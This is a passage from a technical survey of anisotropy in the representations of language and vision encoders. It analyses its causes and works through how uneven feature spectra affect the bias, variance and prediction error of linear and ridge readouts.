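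Pooling also affects the effective sample size. Tokens from the same sentence resemble one another, so pairs of them inflate the sum of squared eigenvalues much as self-pairs do. A sample of 5,000 tokens from 250 sentences can behave more like 250 independent tokens than 5,000, depending on how much of the variance tokens in the same sentence share.

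## How anisotropic are language and vision encoders, and why?

Most encoders that researchers have measured are anisotropic by at least one of the measures above. Studies of language models mostly report average cosine similarity, which responds to the mean of the features. Studies of vision encoders mostly report how fast the eigenvalues decay, so a high value in one field does not contradict a low value in the other.

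### Cosine similarity in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2

Ethayarajh measured the average cosines that started the debate in three models: BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model with recurrent layers. The average was close to zero only in ELMo's input layer, which builds each vector from the word's spelling and ignores the surrounding words. It generally rose with depth, though it was much higher in BERT's next-to-last layer than in its last. Ethayarajh concluded that high similarity is inherent to the use of context, or at least a by-product of it.

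Average cosine responds to the mean but misses uneven eigenvalues, so subtracting the mean can make anisotropy seem to disappear completely. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, who obtained almost perfect isotropy by subtracting the average vector from language-model representations. Nearly any set of points would look isotropic by average cosine after the same step.

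### Outlier coordinates and layer normalisation

Much of the mean can lie in very few coordinates. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified such outlier coordinates in six models of the BERT family and in ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2. It attributes them to layer normalisation, which transformers apply throughout the network. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a token vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies coordinate j by a learned scale γ_j and adds a learned bias β_j. In a few coordinates, both the scale and the bias become unusually large early in training.

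The scale and the bias distort the features in different ways. Suppose 768 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1 reach the last part of this step, and all but one have scale 1 and bias 0. The remaining coordinate then determines both measures:

| The one unusual coordinate | Average cosine | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Scale 1, bias 30 | 0.54 | 768 |
| Scale 10, bias 0 | 0 | 70 |
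| Scale 10, bias 30 | 0.49 | 70 |
| Deleted | 0 | 767 |

Centring undoes the effect of the bias but not that of the scale. Deleting the coordinate undoes both.

However, deleting the outliers can hurt the model. *BERT Busters* disabled them by changing fewer than 0.0001% of the parameters, or about 110 in a BERT with 110 million, and performance fell significantly. The size of the effect varied across the four models outside the BERT family. These results are only weak evidence about readouts, because disabling a coordinate in every layer also disturbs later computations that use it, whereas dropping a coordinate from frozen features removes only that feature.

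Timkey and van Schijndel found that in every model they studied, outlier coordinates were especially sensitive to full stops and to the first position of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a BERT variant), pairs of tokens in the first position had an average cosine above 0.99. Pairs in other positions averaged 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa, so cosines would still have been high without the first position.

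A few outlying tokens could change the spectrum a great deal, though. If a share p of the tokens sits at distance D from the rest along some direction, those tokens add p(1 − p)D² to the variance in that direction. Suppose one token in 500 has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate, about the largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the others are near zero there. The variance of that coordinate is then about 128,000. If the model's other 1,535 coordinates had a variance of 10 each, that coordinate would hold 89% of the total variance, although it would barely vary among 499 of every 500 tokens.

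### Layer profiles of generative language models

Decoders, the language models that generate text one token at a time, seem to be most anisotropic in their middle layers. AIRI, a Russian research institute, reports the same bell-shaped profile for all the decoders it studied, with anisotropy close to 1 in the central layers and lower at both ends. The peak grows during training. Batra and colleagues also cite studies that describe a "compression valley" in the middle layers of such models.

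Chun and colleagues found a different pattern in Llama 3, where the participation ratio rises towards the middle layers and then falls. The difference may be due to their keeping only the last token of each sentence, which leaves out the first position and its extreme values. If most of those last tokens are full stops, most of the vectors also share a component specific to full stops, which centring removes. Measuring one model with both ways of choosing tokens would test this explanation.

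AIRI also reports that text encoders are locally isotropic in almost every layer, meaning that points within a small neighbourhood spread about evenly in all directions. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues) cites a 2021 study by Cai and colleagues that also found local isotropy in transformers with strong global anisotropy. Local isotropy and global anisotropy are compatible because the covariance of a whole dataset is the average covariance within its groups plus the covariance of the group means. If every group is a round cloud but the group means lie along a line, the dataset is anisotropic even though its neighbourhoods are isotropic. A readout that fits one set of weights to all the data depends on the global covariance.

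### Is anisotropy inherent to self-attention?

Godey and colleagues argue that transformers become anisotropic because of self-attention, which lets each token gather information from the others, and not only because of their data. They measured average cosine in every layer of language models that read characters or bytes, of speech models and of vision models. All the character-level models had high values in at least one layer. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer, while the cosine of two random isotropic vectors with 768 entries has a standard deviation of 0.036. Most convolutional image networks, which combine neighbouring pixels with small filters, were close to isotropic.

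Their vision results weaken the claim. The vision transformer ViT had a low average cosine similarity in every layer, and MiT, another transformer, looked isotropic. So did CvT, which they group with the convolutional networks although it also uses self-attention. Machina and Mercer (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They report that the larger Pythia models, a family of open language models, have vectors spread evenly around the origin, and they credit the last layer normalisation. One such family is enough to show that anisotropy is not inherent to transformers, at least the anisotropy that comes from the mean. It does not explain why so many other transformers have large means.

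Godey and colleagues offer an explanation of anisotropy based on queries and keys. In an attention layer, each token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of query i with key j gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores for query i into positive weights that add up to 1. Training tends to favour sharp attention, in which a few tokens get most of the weight. Godey and colleagues argue that a shared drift of queries and keys helps sharpen attention by making the scores larger.

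They first tested this on an untrained block with BERT's initial weights. When they added the same vector to every input, attention became sharper as the vector grew longer, although the effect was small for short vectors. They then used the published training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT replications, to follow the average query and average key of each attention head. As attention sharpened during training, the two averages lined up, in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the late ones.

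Aligned averages can't sharpen attention by themselves, however. If we write query i as q̄ + a_i and key j as k̄ + b_j, where q̄ and k̄ are the averages, the score is

q_i·k_j = q̄·k̄ + a_i·k̄ + q̄·b_j + a_i·b_j

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, and the softmax ignores a constant added to all its inputs. The average query therefore affects attention only through q̄·b_j, which raises the scores of the same keys for every query. A large average query helps when most tokens should attend to the same few targets. These targets could plausibly be the first token and the full stop, which outlier coordinates respond to. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't prove that attention needs anisotropy to become sharp.

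### Vision encoders

Spectra in vision encoders often follow a power law. In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) estimated the decay exponent α in three VGGs, three ResNets and three ViTs, all trained to classify ImageNet, using test images from STL-10, a smaller object-recognition dataset. In the middle layers, α was mostly below 1 in the convolutional networks (the VGGs and ResNets) and mostly above 1 in the ViTs. In the deepest layers, it was near 1 in all nine networks, regardless of their depth. If α were exactly 1, the 2,048 features at the end of a ResNet-50 would have a participation ratio of about 41, or 2% of the directions.

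Their covariance formula does not subtract the mean, but this probably matters little for α. If the mean made the largest of 2,048 eigenvalues ten times too big, the slope of a least-squares line through all the points on the log-log plot would change by less than 0.01, because a single point has little effect on the fit. The error would be larger if the fit used only the first few eigenvalues.

These exponents don't always match the cosine results. ViT has a low average cosine in every layer, yet its middle layers have the steepest spectra of the three families. ResNet-50 looks more isotropic with depth by cosine, but its exponent rises towards 1. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images, and Ghosh and colleagues measured only ViT's summary vector for each image.

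More recent encoders differ in where their spectra are most even. Using photographs of cars, Batra and colleagues measured CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. In CLIP, the effective rank and the isotropy ratio both peak in the middle layers, the reverse of the profile AIRI found for language decoders. In DINOv2, the spectra are more even in the late layers. Every photograph showed a car, so directions that separate cars from other objects contributed almost no variance. A more varied collection could give different profiles.

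### Token frequency

The oldest explanation for large means in language models is that some words are much rarer than others. A language model has an output vector e_w for each word w, and predicts the next word by comparing these vectors with the current representation h. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to e_w is (p_w − 1)h if w is the correct word and p_w h otherwise, where p_w is the probability the model assigns to w. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so almost all its updates push its vector away from h. The vectors of rare words therefore all drift in the same direction, away from the average representation. Many models use the same table for input and output vectors, so this shared drift enters the network at its first layer.

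Godey and colleagues tested this account with models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare input symbols. If rare words were the only cause, the average cosine should have fallen. Instead, it was even higher in models that both read and predict characters or bytes, and extremely high in the decoder of ByT5, a byte-level model. This doesn't cleanly refute the account, because bytes have uneven frequencies too. Ordinary English text uses fewer than half of the 256 possible byte values, so an output layer over bytes still contains entries that are almost never correct. The speech and vision results are better evidence that vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

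Bernas and colleagues looked for an effect of token frequency in current models. They tracked each token's input vector across the training checkpoints of the Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT families and measured its distance from its average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's different training objective and balanced sampling of languages weaken the effect.

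Their theory is that frequent tokens stay in small regions where the data look flat, so training mostly reinforces the few directions along which the data vary there. To test this, they used principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation in early activations. These captured far more gradient energy per direction than directions at right angles to them, often ten or more times as much early in training.

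This result would be likely even if gradients did not cause the anisotropy. The gradient for a linear layer's weights is a sum of products δ_j x_jᵀ, where x_j is a centred activation and δ_j is the error signal. If the error signals were unrelated to the activations, the gradient's expected energy along a direction would be proportional to the activations' variance along it, and so would be largest in the high-variance directions. The test therefore can't distinguish the theory that gradients cause the anisotropy from the reverse possibility, that uneven features produce uneven gradients.

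### Class labels

Training a classifier can also concentrate features in a few directions. If training goes on long enough, the features of each class can shrink towards a single point and the class means can spread out until they are all equally far apart, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named neural collapse. With C classes of equal size, the covariance matrix of the features then has C − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is C − 1. A 768-feature encoder collapsed onto 10 classes has a participation ratio of 9. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the ratio is 999, almost half the maximum. How much anisotropy collapse causes therefore depends on the number of classes relative to the number of features.

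*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) tested the link between classes and isotropy by adjusting ready-made sentence and word vectors directly, together with a linear classifier, for 1,000 steps on four tasks. In each task, IsoScore fell as the vectors formed tighter clusters. Its correlation with the silhouette score, which measures how well points group by label, ranged from −0.81 for classifying text as positive or negative to −0.98 for assigning words to broad categories of meaning.

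Isotropy and clusters can coexist, although Mickus and colleagues argue that they are mathematically incompatible unless every point has its own label. If three clusters with equal numbers of points sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane, and each shrinks to a point, the clusters are perfect and the covariance is a multiple of the identity, so IsoScore is 1. Their proof misses this case because it leaves out a denominator, a simplification they list as a limitation. The conflict is real when there are few classes relative to the number of features. Their positive-or-negative task has two classes and 384 features, so if each class collapsed to a point, only one direction would have any variance and IsoScore would be 0.

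Training with labels can't be the general explanation for the spectra of vision encoders. Ghosh and colleagues compared four ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and three with self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images. In all four, the power-law exponent α was closer to 1 in the deeper layers than in the middle ones. Complete neural collapse also wouldn't produce a power law, because its spectrum is a run of equal eigenvalues followed by zeros.

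### Invariance to augmentation

Many self-supervised methods make altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the encoder to represent the copies alike. This can erase directions altogether. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) analysed a linear network that learns to pull copies of the same image together and push different images apart. In simplified form, the weight w_i on input direction i changes at a rate proportional to

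w_i(B_i − A_i)

where B_i measures how much different images vary along that direction and A_i how much the altered copies of one image do. The weight grows if B_i is larger and decays towards zero if A_i is larger. If the alterations change colour more than real images differ in colour, the network stops representing colour, and the features lose a dimension. When this happens along many directions, the result is dimensional collapse.

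The comparison by Ghosh and colleagues does not isolate the effect of training on altered images. Supervised training also uses random crops and flips, so the supervised network and the three self-supervised ones were probably all trained on altered images. One of the self-supervised methods, Barlow Twins, also penalises correlations between features. Ghosh and colleagues note that a heavy enough penalty would force α to 0, yet α was still near 1 in the network's deeper layers. The penalty applies to the projector's output and not to the encoder features they measured, so the encoder could remain anisotropic. A better test would train one encoder several times with weaker and stronger alterations and compare the spectra.

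### What centring and deletion leave behind

Subtracting the mean removes the high average cosines of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 and of the character-level and speech models. It does not even out the variances, so it would not raise the near-zero isotropy scores that Rudman and Eickhoff report for BERT-type models.

The effect of deleting a few coordinates or directions depends on the shape of the spectrum. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and similar models, one or two directions dominate some layers, and the rest of the spectrum could be much more even. In the extreme case where one of 768 directions holds half the variance and the others share the remainder equally, deleting it raises the participation ratio from 4 to 767. A power-law spectrum has no such dominant direction, so deletion changes it much less. With 768 features and α = 1, the participation ratio rises from 32 to 60 after deleting the largest direction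 and to 103 after deleting the largest three. A ridge readout on a vision encoder with a power-law spectrum must therefore deal with hundreds of low-variance directions, whatever is done to the largest ones.

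## Does anisotropy make a linear readout unstable?

Least squares divides by the eigenvalue of each principal direction, so noise in the training targets has a large effect on the weights of low-variance directions. The predictions can still be stable, because the features in these directions are small and a large error in their weights changes the prediction only slightly. Most proofs that anisotropy destabilises readouts are about the weights rather than the predictions.

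### Bias and variance of the weights

Suppose the answers follow a linear rule with noise, y = wᵀz + ε. Here z is the centred feature vector, w holds the true weights, and the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent across examples. Substituting this rule into the ridge formula gives the error of the fitted weights:

ŵ − w = −λ(S + λI)⁻¹w + (S + λI)⁻¹Zᵀε/n

The term with w is the bias. It would remain if one refitted the readout many times on the same inputs with fresh noise and averaged the results. The term with ε averages to zero, and its spread is the variance. Along the i-th principal direction of the training sample, where the true weight is w_i, the two contribute

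squared bias: λ²w_i² / (μ_i + λ)²

variance: (σ²/n) · μ_i / (μ_i + λ)²

On average, ridge keeps a fraction μ_i/(μ_i + λ) of each true weight. At λ = 1, the even encoder with eigenvalues (1, 1) keeps 50% of both weights. The uneven encoder with eigenvalues (1.9, 0.1) keeps 66% of the weight on body size and 9% of the weight on ear shape.

### The LeJEPA lemmas

Balestriero and LeCun compare an uneven spectrum with an even one that has the same mean eigenvalue μ̄. To compare bias, they choose a task whose true weights w point along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, μ_min. The length of the bias is then λ/(μ_min + λ) times the length of w for the uneven encoder, and λ/(μ̄ + λ) times the length of w for the even one. Since μ_min is below μ̄, the uneven encoder has the larger bias on this task. In the two-feature example, the factors are 0.91 for the uneven encoder and 0.50 for the even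 one.

If the true weights instead point along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the same formula gives a factor of 0.34 for the uneven encoder and still 0.50 for the even one. Every uneven spectrum therefore has a larger bias than the even one on some tasks and a smaller bias on others.

Balestriero and LeCun also plot the cosine similarity between fitted and true weights. They report that it equals 1 only for isotropic features and falls below 1 for anisotropic ones regardless of sample size or penalty. With an even spectrum, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so their direction doesn't change. For the uneven encoder with true weights (1, 1) and λ = 1, the average fitted weights are (0.66, 0.09), and their cosine with the true ones is 0.80. The size of the drop depends heavily on the penalty, and at λ = 0.01 the cosine is 0.999. It also depends on sample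 size, because Balestriero and LeCun don't divide the squared gaps by n. If λ stays fixed on their scale while n grows, the per-sample penalty shrinks and the bias disappears.

For the variance they set λ to zero. The bias vanishes, and the variances of the weights add up to

(σ²/n) Σ 1/μ_i

Because 1/μ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that, for a fixed total variance, the sum of 1/μ over the eigenvalues is smallest when they are equal. With σ²/n = 1, the total weight variance is 2 for the even encoder and 1/1.9 + 1/0.1 ≈ 10.5 for the uneven one, nearly all of it from ear shape.

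The size of this effect depends on the smallest eigenvalues. For 768 features whose eigenvalues follow an exact power law k^(−α), the total weight variance is 3.6 times that of an isotropic encoder at α = 1, 28 times at α = 1.5 and about 420 times at α = 2. The deepest layers of the vision encoders that Ghosh and colleagues measured have α near 1. The participation ratio is a poor guide to the weight variance. When one direction holds half the feature variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, the participation ratio is only 4, but the weight variance only doubles.

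The two lemmas also concern different estimators, because the bias result requires a positive penalty and the variance result assumes none. With a penalty, the variance along a direction with eigenvalue μ is proportional to μ/(μ + λ)², which peaks at μ = λ. Directions with eigenvalues far below λ contribute almost no variance, because ridge shrinks their weights close to zero. At λ = 1, both eigenvalues of the even encoder are at the peak, and its weight variance is 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the uneven encoder. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that anisotropy increases both bias and variance, but at a fixed penalty it can increase bias and reduce variance.

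### An average over tasks

A single bad task is weak grounds for preferring one encoder, and Batra and colleagues prove something stronger about the average. They assume that no direction is more likely than another to matter, so they draw the true weights from a distribution with mean zero and covariance (R²/d)I, where R² is the expected squared length of w. Their Lemma A.3 gives the expected squared weight error as

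Σ_i [ (R²/d) · λ²/(μ_i + λ)² + σ² · μ_i/(μ_i + λ)² ]

Their Theorem A.4 then minimises the bias part for a fixed total variance. The function 1/(μ + λ)² is strictly convex because its second derivative, 6/(μ + λ)⁴, is always positive. Jensen's inequality applies again, so the minimum occurs only when all the eigenvalues are equal.

The proof is correct, but Batra and colleagues describe it in their main text as a guarantee that choosing isotropic features minimises the worst-case error in the estimated weights. The theorem is about an average, and it omits the variance. They leave the variance out on the grounds that it depends on label noise, which differs between datasets. It also depends on the spectrum, though, and not always in the same direction as the bias. Take λ = 1 and true weights with an expected square of 1 in each direction. If σ²/n = 1, the total weight error is 1.00 for the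 even encoder and 1.25 for the uneven one. If σ²/n = 3, the totals are 2.00 and 1.87, and the uneven encoder is better. (A penalty tuned to the noise and to R² would make the even encoder better again on this measure.)

The lemma omits the sample size n, with σ² where a readout fitted to n examples has σ²/n. As a result, its balance between bias and variance is the same for 50 training examples as for 50,000. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) includes the 1/n and derives the estimator's approximate distribution under more general conditions, including noise whose variance differs between examples. The lemma also uses the true covariance in place of the sample covariance, a poor approximation with the 64 examples that Batra and colleagues sometimes use to choose layers.

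In any case, the theorem has little bearing on their method. At their penalty of about 0.000002, a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 loses only 0.02% of its weight in the lemma's formula, so the bias that the theorem minimises is close to zero whether the spectrum is even or uneven. When they varied the penalty a thousandfold, test accuracy with the chosen layers changed by 0.5 points on one text task and 1.3 on another.

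### Least-squares predictions ignore the spectrum

A linear readout can undo an invertible linear change of its features, so the change need not affect its predictions. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* that multiplying the features by any invertible matrix leaves the error of the best linear classifier unchanged. If Q is the matrix and B holds the classifier's weights, then Q⁻¹B makes the same predictions from the new features.

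For least squares, the same is true of the fitted readout and not only of the best possible one. If we replace the feature table Z by ZQ, the formula for the weights gives

(QᵀZᵀZQ)⁻¹QᵀZᵀy = Q⁻¹(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy = Q⁻¹ŵ

and the prediction for a new input is zᵀQQ⁻¹ŵ = zᵀŵ. The two readouts agree on every input, whatever the training sample and however noisy the answers. Balestriero and LeCun compare feature tables with the same column span, which means that an invertible matrix turns one table into the other. Their variance lemma therefore finds a difference in weights between two readouts that make identical predictions.

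Along direction i, the weight has variance σ²/(nμ_i) and the feature it multiplies has variance μ_i. The eigenvalue μ_i cancels in the product, so each direction contributes σ²/n to the prediction variance, and the total over d directions is σ²d/n. In the two-feature example, this total is 2 for both encoders. The uneven encoder's weight on ear shape has a standard deviation of 3.2 instead of 1, but the ear-shape feature has a typical size of 0.32 instead of 1.

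This calculation treats the sample covariance as equal to the true one. For Gaussian features, the exact average is σ²d/(n − d − 1) when n > d + 1, which also doesn't depend on the spectrum. With 768 features and 10,000 training examples, estimating the weights adds 8% to the noise variance, whether the eigenvalues are equal or span six orders of magnitude.

*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) studies the smallest worst-case prediction error that any estimator can achieve when the true weights could be anything. It notes that an invertible linear map of the inputs leaves this error unchanged, so a better estimator would not make it depend on the encoder's spectrum. The spectrum can affect predictions only if the estimator favours some weights over others, as ridge favours small ones.

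Balestriero and LeCun show a picture in which the fitted boundary moves much more for anisotropic data. They used logistic regression, which has the same invariance when it has no penalty. Suppose body size alone separates the two classes, so the boundary should be vertical. When the even encoder's fitted boundary tilts slightly, the uneven encoder's tilts about 4.4 times as much, which is the ratio of the uneven encoder's feature standard deviations. But the uneven encoder's cloud of points is flatter by the same factor, so both boundaries misclassify exactly the same photographs.

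### Ridge with a fixed penalty

The encoders' predictions differ once there is a penalty. We multiply each direction's squared weight error by μ_i to get the prediction error on new inputs like the training inputs. *A Simple Approximation* derives the same weighting for large samples. The table uses σ²/n = 1 throughout and, for ridge, a true weight of 1 on each feature.

| Quantity | Even (1, 1) | Uneven (1.9, 0.1) |
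|---|---|---|
| Least squares: weight variance | 2 | 10.5 |
| Least squares: prediction variance | 2 | 2 |
| Ridge, λ = 1: squared weight bias | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Ridge, λ = 1: weight variance | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Ridge, λ = 1: total weight error | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Ridge, λ = 1: squared prediction bias | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Ridge, λ = 1: prediction variance | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Ridge, λ = 1: total added prediction error | 1.00 | 0.75 |

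With ridge regression, the uneven encoder has the larger weight error but the smaller prediction error. Its largest weight error comes from shrinking the weight on ear shape by 91%, which adds little to the prediction error because ear shape barely varies.

However, this comparison uses true weights of (1, 1), which describe a different task for each encoder. Body size and ear shape each account for half of the target's variance on the even encoder, but body size accounts for 95% of it on the uneven encoder. For a task that draws equally on both features, the true weights on the uneven encoder must be 0.73 and 3.16. Its squared prediction bias is then 0.95 and its total added error is 1.38, which is higher than the even encoder's.

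The same choice affects worst-case arguments about predictions. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, keep the target fixed while they change the spectrum, and consider all targets of equal strength. They prove that equal eigenvalues uniquely minimise the worst-case prediction error for a given penalty and total variance. For targets of variance 1 and λ = 1, the worst squared bias is 0.25 on the even encoder and 0.83 on the uneven one. *A Simple Approximation* instead limits the length of the true weight vector, and the worst case is then proportional to the largest value of μ_i/(μ_i + λ)². For weights of length 1, the worst squared bias is 0.25 on the even encoder and 0.23 on the uneven one. So the lemma about bias in the weights does carry over to predictions, but only if one counts two tasks as equally demanding when their targets have equal variance. The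 result also needs a penalty of appreciable size. Santoso and colleagues note that the extra error vanishes for any spectrum without zero eigenvalues as the penalty goes to zero. (Their analysis leaves out sampling noise.)

### New inputs from a different distribution

The cancellation in least squares relies on new inputs that vary in the same way as the training inputs. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, as in the set-up of *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025). If the new features have variance τ_i along the i-th training direction, the prediction variance of least squares becomes

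(σ²/n) Σ τ_i/μ_i

When every τ_i is 1, this equals the weight variance. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) makes the general point that the squared weight error equals the added prediction error on isotropic inputs. If the uneven encoder's new features have eigenvalues (1, 1), its prediction variance rises from 2 to 10.5.

A shift can also make predictions more stable. If the new photographs vary only in body size, with eigenvalues (2, 0), the uneven encoder's prediction variance falls to 1.05. Predictions become less stable when the data shift towards directions that had little variance in training. The simulations in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) kept the training covariance fixed, varied the test covariance, and fitted linear models without a penalty. The error grew as the test data shifted further into the low-variance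 directions. It also grew with larger shifts in the high-variance directions, as the formula would suggest, since it includes every τ_i. According to *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), the test error of linear regression is proportional to the overall scale of the test covariance, but this does not hold for the nonlinear models in the same study.

If two encoders differ by a linear map, the one with the even spectrum is no better protected against covariate shift. Suppose the new photographs have ten times the variance in ear shape and about half the variance in body size. This shift takes the uneven encoder's feature variances to (1, 1) and the even encoder's from (1, 1) to (0.53, 10). The even encoder's prediction variance is then 0.53 + 10 = 10.5, the same as the uneven encoder's, because the two readouts agree on every photograph.

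The even encoder has an advantage when the disturbance enters after the encoder and is equally large in every direction, as when all the stored features are rounded to the same coarse grid. If rounding adds an error of variance 0.01 to each feature, the prediction's error variance increases by 0.01 times the squared length of the weights. For the task that depends equally on body size and ear shape, the true weights alone contribute 0.02 with the even encoder and 0.105 with the uneven one.

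### Interpreting, training and computing the weights

Unstable weights are a problem for anyone who interprets them. Suppose ear shape doesn't affect the answer and body size contributes a variance of 1 to the target. On the uneven encoder, the least-squares weight for body size averages 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.73. The weight for ear shape averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the irrelevant feature will usually get the weight that is larger in magnitude. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation solves this, because the rescaled weights have variance σ²/n in every direction and their true values are the same for both encoders.

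Batra and colleagues go further, treating a small weight error as evidence that the readout has recovered the causal mechanism behind the answers, but this inference is hard to justify. An invertible linear map of the representation can change all the weights without changing the predictions, so the weights depend on the encoder's choice of coordinates as well as on the task. A ridge fit also cannot distinguish a cause of the answer from something merely correlated with it.

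With large training sets, engineers often fit the readout by gradient descent and stop after a fixed number of steps, which can leave the weights along directions with small μ_i far from their least-squares values. Starting from zero with step size η, the weight along direction i covers a fraction 1 − (1 − ημ_i)^t of the distance to its least-squares value in t steps. Gradient descent becomes unstable if η is much larger than 1/μ_max. At η = 1/μ_max, the even encoder's readout reaches its least-squares solution in one step. The uneven encoder's weight on ear shape covers 42% of the distance in ten steps and needs 86 steps to cover 99%. For 768 features with a power-law spectrum and α = 1, the slowest direction needs about 3,500 steps to get that far.

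Stopping gradient descent after t steps at learning rate η acts roughly like a ridge penalty of 1/(ηt), so it reintroduces the bias along low-variance directions even without an explicit penalty. This bias is harmless when those directions carry only noise, but when they help predict the target, comparing two encoders after the same short training run will show a difference that would disappear if both runs continued.

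Numerical precision also limits how accurately the weights can be computed. Solving for them from the covariance matrix can lose about one significant digit for each factor of ten in the condition number. Because 32-bit arithmetic carries about seven significant digits, a condition number of a million may leave only one correct digit in the weights, while 64-bit arithmetic keeps about ten. Batra and colleagues use their tiny penalty to limit this loss. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, the penalty caps the condition number at about 500,000. Computing the weights from a singular value decomposition of the feature table avoids much of the loss without any penalty, because the table's condition number is only the square root of the covariance matrix's.

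## When does anisotropy help or hurt a ridge readout across tasks?

Ridge shrinks the weights of low-variance directions the most, so an uneven spectrum lowers prediction error on some tasks and raises it on others. The effect on a given task depends on how the eigenvalues compare with the target power, the part of the target's variance that each principal direction explains.

### The best shrinkage for each direction

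Dividing a centred feature by its standard deviation √μ_i gives a whitened feature with variance 1. If the true weight on the original feature is w_i, the true coefficient on the whitened one is a_i = √μ_i · w_i. The target power of direction i is a_i².

Suppose the training set is large enough for the sample covariance to be close to the true one. Least squares then estimates every a_i with the same error variance, σ²/n. Ridge multiplies each estimate by a shrinkage factor

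s_i = μ_i / (μ_i + λ)

and the prediction error is the sum over directions of

(1 − s_i)² a_i² + s_i² σ²/n

The first term is signal that the shrinkage throws away, and the second is noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives the best factor for that direction:

s_i* = a_i² / (a_i² + σ²/n)

A direction whose target power equals σ²/n should keep half of its estimated coefficient, and one with nine times that power should keep 90%.

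Ridge can't set these factors separately because it uses a single λ for all d directions. Its factors are all optimal only if μ_i/λ equals a_i² divided by σ²/n for every i, so **the best spectrum for ridge is proportional to target power**. Since a_i² = μ_i w_i², this means that all the true weights should have the same magnitude, and the best λ is then σ²/n divided by the squared weight. Equal eigenvalues satisfy this matching rule only if every whitened direction carries the same target power.

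Body size and ear shape illustrate how much a mismatch increases the error. The table assumes σ²/n = 1 and targets with variance 2, and λ is tuned separately for each entry. The last column gives the error with the best factor in each direction.

| Share of target power in body size | Even encoder (1, 1) | Uneven encoder (1.9, 0.1) | Best factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
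| 77% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.67 |

The uneven encoder matches the rule exactly when body size carries 95% of the target power, because body size also accounts for 95% of the encoder's variance. But it still has lower error than the even encoder whenever body size carries more than about 77% of the target power. Below that its error is higher, by 61% for a target that depends on ear shape alone.

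These gaps shrink as the training set grows. With a hundred times as many examples, σ²/n is 0.01, and on the 50% target the errors are 0.0198 for the even encoder and 0.0199 for the uneven one. The best penalty depends on n, but the matching rule doesn't.

The even encoder's error is the same in every row because its single shrinkage factor treats all directions alike. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) shows a similar effect in high dimensions, where the bias with isotropic features depends only on the length of the true weight vector. Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, proves a stronger result for isotropic Gaussian features. Tuned ridge has the same error for every weight vector of a given length, so its worst case equals its average, and as d grows no other estimator has a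 better worst case. The best argument for isotropy is that it makes performance predictable when nobody knows the direction of the target. The last column of the table shows the drawback, which is that someone who does know the direction could often do better.

### The spectrum as a penalty

If we know the target power in each direction, using a separate penalty for each direction has the same effect as changing the encoder. On the even encoder with the 95% target, penalties of 0.53 on body size and 10 on ear shape give the factors 0.66 and 0.09. The error falls from 1.00 to 0.75, the same as with the uneven encoder and one penalty.

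Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, state that ridge with any positive definite penalty matrix is equivalent to ordinary ridge on suitably rescaled features. They also give the best estimator linear in the answers, which uses a penalty proportional to the inverse of the expected squared weights. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, find that in many settings this inverse is the best weighting for an optimally tuned ridge penalty, whatever the eigenvalues of the features.

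An encoder's spectrum therefore biases a ridge readout toward tasks that depend on high-variance features. Such a feature needs only a small weight to move the prediction, and ridge penalises small weights only lightly. The readout needs fewer examples when the task does depend on those features. When it doesn't, whitening the features before fitting can remove the bias, provided there is enough data to estimate the covariance.

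### Two ways of having no preferred task

When the later tasks are unknown, the natural prior over tasks treats all directions alike. There are two ways to do this, and they lead to opposite recommendations about predictions.

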